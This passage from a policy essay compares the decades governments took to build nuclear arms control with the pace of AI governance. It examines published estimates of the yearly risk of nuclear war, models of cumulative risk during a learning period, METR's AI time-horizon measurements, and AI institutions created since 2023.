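In several of these cases, the crisis seems only to have sped up proposals that someone had already drafted. Governments had proposed both the hotline and the partial test ban before the missile crisis. A crisis can also produce something new, but this may take much longer. When the IAEA reformed its inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, it had to work out new rules, which took almost six years.

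Having a proposal ready was not enough either, because it also had to suit both governments. The United Nations still had the Baruch proposals on file during the Berlin blockade and the Korean War, and neither crisis revived them. During the second Berlin crisis, Khrushchev rejected an atmospheric test ban without inspectors, then accepted much the same idea less than two years later.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that people support arms control for different purposes, which it calls disarmament, stability and advantage, and that successful agreements have served more than one of them. Its main example is the ABM Treaty. Support from people with different purposes can make an agreement possible without a crisis, because they do not have to agree on why they want it.

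The claim about existing drafts is also hard to disprove. By 1962 governments and experts had proposed some version of most measures that later became treaties, so almost any agreement after a crisis would have had a predecessor. Asking what changed after the crisis is more informative. For example, both governments became willing to treat the hotline separately from general disarmament, and this small change removed the main obstacle.

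### Learning the wrong lesson

A leader who survives a crisis may conclude that he should avoid the next one, or that firmness wins. In November 1962 Kennedy told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that the United States had got its way over Cuba "because it had superior conventional and nuclear forces", and that the West should therefore strengthen both. Kennedy may have been saying what a nervous ally wanted to hear. Cameron reports that by the time of the test ban Kennedy understood that even an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation.

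The argument still affected policy. McNamara told the Senate that the test ban could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing, which the ban still permitted. Belief in superiority helped get the treaty approved, and it also supported the arms race, which the treaty did not limit.

Kennedy and McNamara also judged the crisis without important facts. After McNamara learned in the 1990s what the Soviet Union had deployed in Cuba, he said that "the world came within a hair breadth of nuclear war" (Toton and Scouras 2019). Recent histories increasingly treat the outcome as a lucky escape rather than an American victory, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*. If a near-disaster looks like a success for thirty years, leaders can easily conclude from it that they can take more risk.

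Soviet leaders may have learned a different lesson, that the weaker side has to back down. Norris and Kristensen estimate that the Soviet stockpile grew by about 500 warheads a year from 1955 to 1963 and by about 1,100 a year from 1963 to 1972. The faster growth after the Cuban missile crisis fits the idea that humiliation drove the build-up, but does not prove it. The Soviet Union was already building quickly before the crisis, and in 1963 it still had less than a sixth as many warheads as the United States, which was reason enough to continue.

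The build-up eventually brought the parity that made SALT I acceptable to Moscow. If the Cuban crisis did encourage the build-up, it both enlarged the arsenals and, a decade later, helped to produce the first ceiling on missiles. Simply counting crises and institutions would miss this effect, because it was slow and came only through larger arsenals.

### The limits of comparing cases

The comparison covers five crises and five agreements, counting SALT I as one, so a single judgement can change the result. Of the five agreements, only the hotline clearly followed from a crisis. If the test ban were also counted as a clear case instead of a mixed one, the share would double to two in five.

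The cases are not independent either. The IAEA already existed when the NPT needed inspectors, and the SALT I agreements reused the test ban's wording on withdrawal. The quarrel over Berlin was still unresolved when Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba. Each case changed the conditions for the next, so the five agreements provide less evidence than five independent ones would. Adding later nuclear powers such as India and Pakistan would only partly help, because their governments could study what the superpowers had done. Arms Control Wonk's *Nuclear Learning* points out that countries which acquire the bomb later can follow, reject or adapt existing models.

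The most serious limit of this comparison is that every crisis in the table ended without nuclear war. If Kennedy's reported odds for Cuba were right, then out of 100 worlds that reached October 1962, between 33 and 50 would have gone to war. Historians in the remaining worlds could point to agreements like the hotline as evidence that governments learn from crises. Anyone who hopes that crises will produce institutions also needs to know the odds of surviving them, which can't be estimated from a list of treaties.

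## Estimates of the yearly probability of nuclear war

Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in a hundred. Researchers have since tried to estimate the risk more systematically, by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to war, by drawing inferences from the decades without a nuclear war, and by modelling false alarms. Many of their central estimates are around 1 percent a year, but the ranges are very wide and the estimates rely on much of the same evidence.

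If the probability of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, someone who lives to 85 has a better than even chance of seeing one. Some estimates are for the first use of a nuclear weapon between the superpowers, some are for a full-scale war, and some are only for a war that starts with a false alarm.

### The odds in October 1962

Kennedy's odds come from his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, who published them in 1965. Other participants judged the danger very differently, according to *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022). Douglas Dillon, an adviser, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange, while McNamara feared he might not live to see another Saturday night.

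None of them knew that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. American destroyers dropped small depth charges to make the submarines surface, and one captain reportedly ordered his crew to arm a torpedo before another officer persuaded him not to use it. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter of a 2021 book from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Hellman thinks around 25 percent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the crew would have used it. The Americans who wanted to invade Cuba also did not know that Soviet troops there had battlefield nuclear weapons.

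These facts make Bundy's figure look too low, but they do not show that Kennedy's was right. Soviet records also contain some reassuring evidence. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012) reports that Moscow considered letting its commander in Cuba use battlefield nuclear weapons against an invasion, but then ordered him not to use any. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2013) points out that Kennedy may have meant any war with the Soviet Union, not only a nuclear one, and that his estimate changed from day to day.

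ajj (2022), in *War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)*, spreads Kennedy's estimate of one in three over 38 years of the Cold War and gets about 1.05 percent a year. Bundy's estimate of one in a hundred, spread the same way, gives about 0.026 percent a year, a fortieth as much. Both rates include only the risk from a single crisis.

### Multiplying the steps to war

Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident by breaking it down into smaller failures and multiplying their probabilities. In 2008 Hellman applied this method to nuclear deterrence. To keep the problem manageable, he considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba. His 2012 account goes through the calculation:

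- **An event that could start a crisis.** He counted three in fifty years, or 6 percent a year. They were the American missiles in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba in the 1980s, and American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe.
- **The event becomes a major crisis.** One of the three did, so he used a third. This gives one crisis every fifty years, or 2 percent a year.
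- **The crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon.** He put this at 10 to 50 percent, which gives 0.2 to 1 percent a year.
- **Nuclear use becomes a full-scale war.** He again used 10 to 50 percent, which gives 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year.

The choice of initiating events does not affect the result. Three events in fifty years, one of which became a crisis, give a rate of one crisis in fifty years, and so would ten events if only one became a crisis. The estimate therefore depends on the rate of crises, which is inferred from a single case, and on how dangerous that crisis was. One crisis in fifty years is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.05 to 11 percent a year.

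How dangerous the crisis was is a matter of judgement. Hellman discounted the views of Bundy and Dillon because they did not know about the Soviet weapons. If he had kept Bundy's 1 percent as the bottom of his range, his estimate of the yearly probability of nuclear use would have had a lower bound of 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent.

Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every other cause of war, but it is a lower bound only if his inputs are not too high. News reports made the result sound firmer than it was. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (Blackman, 2009) reported that a child born at the time had at least a 10 percent risk of early death from nuclear war. Hellman's own estimates of the lifetime risk of a full-scale war range from 1.5 percent to about 33 percent.

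Hellman later estimated the total risk by ruling out other possibilities. At 10 percent a year, he argued, there should have been about six nuclear wars in sixty years, and the chance of seeing none would have been one in 400. At 0.1 percent a year, the world would last about a thousand years on average under the present system, which would mean surviving ten to twenty crises like the Cuban missile crisis. He thought that unlikely. This left about 1 percent a year, by which he means between a third of a percent and 3 percent. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, told Hellman that he agreed.

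The argument against a yearly probability of 10 percent is strong, but the argument against 0.1 percent is weaker. Hellman puts the risk of full-scale war in a crisis like Cuba at more than 10 percent. At a 10 percent risk, one such crisis every sixty years adds only about 0.17 percent a year. Each would need a 60 percent chance of ending in war to add 1 percent a year. Most of his estimate must therefore come from a higher risk per crisis or from other causes.

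In October 2022 Hellman compared the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once a year, which implies a yearly risk of about 17 percent. Four years at that rate would leave a 48 percent chance of no nuclear war, so the absence of one is weak evidence against his estimate.

### Updating on crises and false alarms

Lundgren used Bayesian statistics, in which a researcher starts with a probability, called a prior, and revises it as evidence comes in. His prior for crises was 21.3 percent, the average of Bundy's odds and the midpoint of Kennedy's range (41.7 percent).

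He then assumed that a nuclear war over Cuba would first require a major military provocation, such as an American invasion, and that half of such provocations would lead to nuclear war. His starting estimate for the chance of a provocation was therefore 42.7 percent. He treated this estimate as equivalent to having observed half a provocation in about 1.17 crises. The real crisis ended without a provocation, so adding it gives half a provocation in 2.17 crises, or 23 percent. Halving that gives an 11.5 percent chance of nuclear war.

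Lundgren treated all the other Cold War crises together as equal to a second Cuban Missile Crisis. Because both passed without a major provocation, he lowered his estimate to 7.5 percent for each, or 14.3 percent for the two combined.

For false alarms, he gave each mishap a number of units based on how easily someone might have mistaken it for an attack, then multiplied the units by the chance that such a mistake would lead to war.

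| Kind of mishap | Number | Units each | Total units | Chance that a mistake leads to war | War-risk units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During a crisis | 40 | 1 | 40 | 30% | 12.0 |
| Outside a crisis | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 10% | 2.0 |
| False warning of a missile attack | 8 | 5 | 40 | 13–76% | 21.4 |
| Total | 88 | | 100 | | 35.4 |

Missile warnings count for most because leaders may have fifteen minutes or less to decide. Under a policy called launch on warning, a country fires its missiles before the incoming ones land, so a false alarm could start a war by itself. The eight warnings are:

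- one in 1979, when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on American warning screens
- two in 1980, caused by a faulty computer chip
- one in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite reported five American missiles
- three that Lundgren assigns to Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that Soviet leaders apparently feared was cover for an attack
- one in 1995, when Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket.

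Lundgren counts one mishap in the whole list as a mistake. Adding his prior gives 1.5 mistakes in 105 units, or 1.4 percent per unit. He then leaves out the 1995 alarm, which came after the Cold War, and gets a 34.9 percent chance of war from mishaps. Adding the crises brings the total to 44.3 percent over 44 years, or 1.3 percent a year.

The single mistake is the satellite alarm of 26 September 1983, which is an odd choice because Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he had no hard evidence. Lundgren counts it as a mistake because the Soviet warning system and its procedures had failed, and only Petrov's departure from those procedures kept the error from going further. Leaving out the incident lowers the estimated chance of war from mishaps from 34.9 to 14.6 percent, and the combined figure to about 27 percent, or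 0.7 percent a year. Counting it as a correct decision would have almost the same effect.

Lundgren tested seven of his assumptions by halving and doubling them. The 44-year risk ranges from 7.3 percent with all seven at their most optimistic to 91.2 percent with all seven at their most pessimistic. He also gives a higher estimate of 60.9 percent, which includes events that could have happened but did not, such as a conventional world war that turned nuclear.

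### How a false alarm becomes a launch

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled how a false alarm could reach a president. When one sensor system suggests an attack, American operators hold a conference to check it. They held between 43 and 255 of these conferences a year from 1977 to 1983. If a different kind of sensor seems to confirm the warning, they hold a threat assessment conference, and there were either none or two of these in each of those years. The next step would bring in the president, who would decide whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues know of no American alarm that went that far, but they treat the Russian reaction to the Norwegian rocket as equivalent.

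In the model, leaders consider launching during calm periods only if two kinds of sensor indicate an attack. In a crisis, a single warning that nobody can explain in time may be enough. Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, drawing the uncertain inputs from ranges.

| Assumption | Mean, per year | Median, per year | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02–7% |
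| Leaders would believe one only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001–5% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of runs produce very high risks.

The hardest input to estimate is the chance that a leader would launch after a convincing false alarm, because none ever has. Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, so one case in which a leader does not launch lowers the average probability only from a half to a third. This method tends to produce high estimates when there is little data. The false-alarm figures they used were also already about thirty years old. On the other hand, the model leaves out many ways a warning system could fail, and all deliberate attacks.

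### Official figures and surveys

The compilation by ajj gives US government estimates of 10 percent a year at the beginning of the Cold War, 0.5 to 2 percent in the 1960s and 1970s, and 0.1 percent in the 1980s. The documents cited in the footnotes do not form a consistent series, so these figures do not reliably show a steady decline as arms control developed.

The 10 percent estimate comes from a 1953 journal article about war damage insurance by Hirshleifer, an economist at RAND, a research organisation working for the military. According to ajj, its assumptions resemble those behind later estimates for especially dangerous years. For the 1960s and 1970s, one source is Kennedy's odds, spread over the Cold War. The rest of the estimates come from *The case for civil defense*, a 1972 report published by the Office of Civil Defense, which had an obvious interest in the subject. The report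 gives a median of 0.5 percent and a mean of 1 percent from the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1970, and a median of 1 percent and a mean of 2 percent from the Office itself. The 0.1 percent estimate comes from a 1983 planning guide by the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which put the probability at one in a thousand "or less".

Petrov's alarm and Able Archer also happened in 1983, and by Lundgren's method those events alone imply about a 15 percent chance of war that year, around 150 times the planning guide's figure. The agency could hardly have known about incidents that were still secret or had not happened yet, which is a good reason to distrust official estimates from the time.

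Later figures vary just as much. ajj lists 0.24 percent a year from a Coast Guard assessment and 0.11 percent from the insurance market Lloyd's. Admiral James Stavridis put the probability at 10 percent in 2017, during the tension over North Korea, compared with 1 percent the year before.

Expert surveys often cover more than nuclear war between states. In a survey by Senator Richard Lugar that Barrett and colleagues used, the most common answer for the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years was about 5 percent. But 79 percent of respondents expected terrorists to carry it out, so the answers are of little use for estimating the chance of war between states. Barrett and colleagues also think the survey's design pushed the estimates up.

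### Why agreement around 1 percent is weak evidence

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly probability | Evidence it shares with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 method | Nuclear use through a crisis over Cuba | 0.2–1% | The 1962 crisis and participants' odds |
| Hellman, 2022 | Major nuclear war, before the war in Ukraine | About 1% | The 1962 crisis and the absence of war |
| Lundgren | Crises and mishaps, 1945–89 | 1.3% | Kennedy's and Bundy's odds, known false alarms |
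| Barrett and colleagues | War by false alarm, from about 1975 | Median 0.3% or 0.9% | Hellman's crisis rate, known false alarms |

The estimates are not independent. If historians decided that the Cuban crisis was much less dangerous than Kennedy thought, three of the four would be lower. Barrett and colleagues check their model by comparing their median of 0.9 percent with Hellman's estimate of 1 percent. But they took their rate of crises from him, and his estimate covers nuclear war from all causes, while theirs covers only war caused by false alarms.

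These estimates also depend on which close calls the public knows about. Bennett, in the same book as Hellman's chapter, warns that the list of known close calls will remain biased and incomplete because governments keep records secret. A fuller list could raise the estimates, or lower them if it showed that operators routinely caught false alarms long before they became dangerous. Lundgren's 1.4 percent, for example, would fall if there were many more harmless mishaps than he assumed.

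### What one history without a war can show

Seventy-seven years have passed since the first Soviet test without a nuclear war. If the yearly probability had been constant, the chance of such a record would be:

| Yearly probability | Chance of no war in 77 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 68% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

The absence of nuclear war so far makes a yearly probability of 10 percent very hard to believe, but it barely helps in choosing between lower rates. A record without war is only twice as likely at 0.1 percent a year as at 1 percent. The years between the first Soviet test and SALT I are consistent with any rate up to about 12 percent, and the years since SALT I with any rate up to about 5 percent, so the absence of war cannot show whether the risk fell after SALT I.

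The absence of nuclear war so far may be even weaker evidence of low risk than the table suggests, because only survivors can look back. Suppose there are 100 possible histories with a 50 percent chance of war, and a war would kill four-fifths of humanity. The 50 peaceful histories keep their full populations, while the 50 with a war have only as many people left as 10 peaceful ones. So 50 out of every 60 people, or 83 percent, would look back on a peaceful past. If the chance of war were 5 percent, 99 percent would. A survivor is therefore almost as likely to look back on peace in the dangerous case as in the safe one, even though a peaceful history is almost twice as likely in the safe one.

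Researchers disagree about whether to count people or histories. Lundgren treats survival as ordinary evidence, and on that view each decade without nuclear war should lower our estimate of the risk. If we should count people instead, each such decade should lower it by less.

Close calls avoid part of this problem because survivors can study them. But the most dangerous close calls were the most likely to end in war, so those that survivors know about may be less dangerous than the typical one.

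### Did the risk fall as arms control matured?

The estimates suggest that the risk peaked in October 1962. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10 percent of all the risk since 1955. No later confrontation between the superpowers came as close to war, which is the best reason to think the danger from crises fell after 1963. The hotline and improved relations of that year may have helped, but none of these models measures their effect.

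The danger from false alarms probably rose after SALT I. All eight of Lundgren's missile warnings date from 1979 or later, and they account for 21.4 of his 35.4 units of war risk. He assumes that launch on warning began in 1976. He estimates that mishaps would have carried an 18 percent risk of war over 44 years if the whole Cold War had been like the years before that change, and a 70.7 percent risk if it had all been like the years after. He puts the chance of the Cuban crisis ending in nuclear war at 14.1 percent, and the chance for a similar crisis in the early 1980s at 36.9 percent.

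Lundgren does not give separate estimates for the years before and after SALT I, but his figures allow a rough split. If all the crisis risk falls before May 1972 and the ordinary mishaps outside crises are spread evenly, the yearly risk is about 1.2 percent before SALT I and 1.6 percent from then until 1989. Without the Petrov incident, the figures are 0.8 and 0.6 percent, so the later period looks slightly safer. That difference could disappear, because Lundgren dates the last Cold War crisis to the Middle East war of 1973, which would move some of the crisis risk to the later period. His estimates therefore do not clearly show that the yearly risk fell after the superpowers limited their missiles.

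This is not very surprising, since SALT I limited launchers and missile defences but did not address how quickly leaders had to respond to a warning. Barrett and colleagues estimate that if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. That would not require destroying any warheads, but each government would need a way to verify where the other's submarines were.

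## Models of how much risk a learning period adds

Many published estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war are around 1 percent. A risk of that size adds up over the decades it took to establish effective arms control. If the probability is *p* every year, the chance of getting through *n* years without a war is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the cumulative risk, or the chance of at least one war, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

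| Yearly probability | Over 18 years, to the hotline and test ban | Over 27 years, to SALT I |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 16.5% | 23.8% |
| 3% | 42.2% | 56.1% |

The cumulative risk depends much more on the yearly probability than on the choice of end date. At 1 percent a year, ending the period at SALT I rather than the test ban raises the risk by less than half. Going from 0.1 to 1 percent a year raises the risk through SALT I about ninefold, from 2.7 percent to nearly one in four. Some people might accept a 2.7 percent chance of nuclear war while governments learned to control the bomb, but a chance of nearly one in four is hard to defend.

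### When institutions lower the risk

A constant yearly risk implies that governments learn nothing useful. If the risk is instead 2 percent in the first year and better institutions cut it by a tenth every year after that, to 1.8 percent, 1.62 percent and so on, the cumulative risk levels off at about 18 percent. At a constant 2 percent a year, it would reach 42 percent in 27 years.

In this example, about two-thirds of the summed risk comes in the first ten years. If governments take ten years to start making progress, the eventual total risk is 33 percent instead of 18.

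The example is also optimistic, because it lets the risk fall to zero. If the risk stopped falling at 0.2 percent a year, each further century would carry an 18 percent chance of war. Estimates of nuclear risk do not clearly show a decline after SALT I, so the constant rate may be closer to what happened.

### What faster technology does to the total

Suppose a new technology carries *k* times as much risk per year as nuclear weapons did. If institutions need a fixed number of calendar years to learn to control it, the summed yearly risk is also *k* times as large. With *k* = 3, 27 years at 1 percent risk per year become 27 years at 3 percent.

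If institutions respond to events such as crises and accidents, and those events also come three times as fast, governments need only nine years instead of 27. Nine years at 3 percent a year carry almost the same cumulative risk as 27 years at 1 percent. The middle column below assumes that half of the 27 years are fixed and half shrink as events speed up.

| Danger per year (*k*) | Fixed calendar time | Half and half | Driven by events |
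|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 42.0% | 33.6% | 23.9% |
| 3 | 56.1% | 42.2% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 56.4% | 24.2% |

Faster technology can shorten some of the delays before arms control. SALT I had to wait for the Soviet Union to catch up, which would have happened sooner with faster missile production. Other steps take about as long however fast the technology moves. Congress took about a year after Trinity to pass the Atomic Energy Act, even though it had no foreign government to persuade. The IAEA took three and a half years to write inspection rules for small reactors, the nearest nuclear equivalent of a technical standard. Reforming its inspections after the Gulf War took almost six years, and ratifying a treaty can add months more.

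Treaties usually took a long time because governments did not yet want an agreement, so that part of the delay probably depends on events. For laws and standards, a larger share of the delay is fixed, because drafting, hiring and testing take up more of the total.

Even a small fixed share of the delay matters if the technology moves fast enough. Suppose that 24 of the 27 years shrink as events speed up, while three years of procedure do not. With *k* = 3, the wait is 11 years at an annual risk of 3 percent, and the cumulative risk is 28 percent, not much above the nuclear figure. With *k* = 10, the wait is 5.4 years at an annual risk of 10 percent, and the cumulative risk is 43 percent. In that case, procedure accounts for more than half of the wait.

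The event-driven assumption also holds only if governments learn as much from crises that come close together as from crises years apart. McNamara found out only in the 1990s what the Soviet Union had deployed in Cuba. If three such crises had come in three years, the later ones might have added danger without governments learning much from them.

### Measurements of AI's speed

Nobody has measured *k* for AI. The best-known measure of speed is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For its January 2026 estimates, METR (2026) raised from 14 to 31 the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon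 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the doubling time on METR's original chart.

These rates differ more than they seem to. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows a little over threefold a year, one that doubles every four months grows eightfold, and one that doubles every 89 days grows about seventeenfold.

The tests have also become too easy to measure the newest models well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged set of tasks "nearly saturated", and METR later warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with them. It estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended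 tasks. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the systems hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for them than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

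Progress on everyday work looks slower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents at the company completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March and 46 percent in October. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Part of the gap arises because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

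METR has also compared Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress. Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers easily checked tasks. If the figure is right, a law that takes five years to write would now have to cover as much progress as used to take nearly ten years.

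Task length does not measure danger. A model that can break into a power company's network in an hour may be far more dangerous than one that can work for a week on a mathematical proof. The harm also depends on who has access to the model, what safeguards it has, how many copies are running and how well possible targets defend themselves. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) acknowledged that it was unclear how rising capabilities corresponded to real-world impact. If risk did double every four months along with task length, a yearly risk of 0.1 percent would pass 50 percent in three years. But there is no evidence for such a link, so the doubling time cannot serve as *k*.

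### Trading growth against extinction

How much risk is worth taking also depends on what people get in return. Nuclear weapons offered most people little besides deterrence, but AI may make them much richer. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) uses an economic model to study when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop.

In the model described in a lecture summary by Markus Academy (2023), a planner chooses how many years to use AI. Each year of use raises consumption and adds a risk of extinction. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the utility, or well-being, people get from consumption.

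Suppose consumption grows by 10 percent a year, the extinction risk is 1 percent a year, and a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. Suppose also that utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. After *T* years, utility is 6 + 0.1*T*. Another year adds 0.1, which outweighs a 1 percent risk of losing everything as long as utility is below 10. Utility reaches 10 after 40 years, when people are about 55 times richer and the cumulative risk of extinction is 33 percent. The Digital Speaker's *AI* reports roughly these figures as Jones's result, that people might accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe for a 50-fold rise in income.

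The same technology could justify a long learning period or almost none, depending on how much extra income is worth to people who are already rich. If utility is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to its starting level, a year of life is still worth six times a year's consumption at first, but utility can never exceed 7. With the same growth and risk, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a cumulative risk of about 4 percent.

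In this version of the model the yearly risk never falls, so waiting for better safeguards has no benefit. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to allow pauses. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code and found that a pause was optimal under some assumptions. A more basic objection is that a single planner accepts the risk for everyone, including people who would gain little from the growth.

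### Can faster growth make the world safer?

Jones's planner can end the risk by stopping, but a halt to nuclear weapons research in 1950 would have left the existing bombs in place. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a situation where risk remains after a halt. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises the risk of catastrophe is typically positive and may be high.

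Faster growth can reduce cumulative risk by shortening the time spent at a dangerous level of technology. If the world has to pass through a stage that carries a 1 percent yearly risk, the cumulative risk is 26 percent if the stage lasts 30 years and 14 percent if it lasts 15. This assumes that the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, whereas in the earlier calculation with *k*, faster technology raised the risk in each year.

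Growth may also make people more willing to pay for safety. As people get richer, they value further consumption less and staying alive more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a formula in which the yearly risk is proportional to *C*^ε × *x*^β, where *C* is consumption and 1 − *x* is the share of output that society gives up to reduce the risk. If ε is 1 and β is 2, doubling consumption doubles the risk, but giving up 30 percent of output cuts it by about half. Risk can therefore rise while a society is poor and fall once it is rich enough to give up that much output. Economists call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve sometimes drawn for pollution.

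The argument is weaker when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than living with it. If each risky experiment has a fixed chance of disaster, doing the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. The total rises if haste makes the experiments more dangerous, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge in a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), a blog post about their work. For example, if doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, the work takes half as long but the total risk doubles. An AI company that cuts its safety tests from six months to three to keep up with a rival may be increasing total risk in this way.

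There are several other objections:

- **Safety may come too late or cost too much.** In an earlier paper, Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth*, found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish rapidly.
- **The peak may be too high.** A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubts that the argument holds for advanced AI, where hurrying towards the peak could be fatal. Spending more on safety at the same rate of growth might be better.
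- **Consumption may be the wrong cause.** Harris (2023), in *Summary*, sets out the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that the worst risks come from growth in technology, so consuming less would do little to reduce them.
- **Rivals may not buy safety when they get rich.** A comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology at any level of wealth.

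The nuclear record supports the last objection. The United States was the world's richest country during its fastest nuclear build-up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for bad policy, but their most hopeful results depend on governments increasing safety spending as the danger grows. Governments took decades to do this for nuclear weapons, so the model largely leaves out the delay that made the nuclear learning period dangerous.

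### When one failure is final

People can learn from a crisis only if they survive it. If each crisis has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and governments need three crises to build adequate institutions, the total chance of catastrophe is 27 percent. If the chance per crisis is 50 percent, the total rises to 87.5 percent. The speed of the technology doesn't change these figures, which depend only on the number of crises and how dangerous each one is.

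Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers the extreme case. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, no global authority can reliably solve problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population,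 or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would make the same discovery, and a ban on the materials would probably come only after several cities had been destroyed. Real bombs need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. That difficulty, which Bostrom considers luck, kept the number of nuclear powers small and gave IAEA inspectors material they could count.

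Bostrom does not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, only that nobody should be confident it is false. The hypothesis is hard to apply because nobody can tell in advance which inventions are "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them. The protection he discusses, which in some scenarios includes worldwide surveillance, would also give governments enormous power to abuse. But if such a technology exists, the acceptable governance lag is zero or less, because the controls may have to be in place before anyone invents it. The nearest nuclear precedent is Bohr's failed attempt in 1944 to start talks before the bomb existed.

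## AI institutions since 2023 measured against the nuclear timeline

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, three and a half years after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Moscow–Washington hotline agreement came almost eighteen years after the Trinity nuclear test. Going by these dates alone, governments are dealing with AI about five times as fast as they dealt with nuclear weapons.

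The dates make the newer agreement look better than it is, because the 2026 statements promise a channel without describing it. The 1963 memorandum listed the equipment and each side's duties, and the line opened ten weeks after the two governments signed. Most AI institutions created since 2023 fail at least one of the three tests for nuclear agreements: being in force, binding someone, and letting others check compliance. Those that pass are European Union and American state laws, which bind companies within one jurisdiction, not rival governments.

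### The dates

The table counts years from the release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Where a cell has two figures, the second is the time until a law, or the power to enforce it, took or will take effect.

| Step | Date | Years from GPT-4 | Legal force | Means of checking | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 30 Oct 2023 | 0.6 | Binding until revoked | Developers' reports to the government | Revoked 20 Jan 2025 |
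| Bletchley Declaration | 1 Nov 2023 | 0.6 | None | None | Further summits |
| UK AI Safety Institute | 2 Nov 2023 | 0.6 | No power over companies | Tests of models that companies share | Leading models tested, some before release |
| Seoul company commitments | 21 May 2024 | 1.2 | None | Companies' own publications | Several safety frameworks published |
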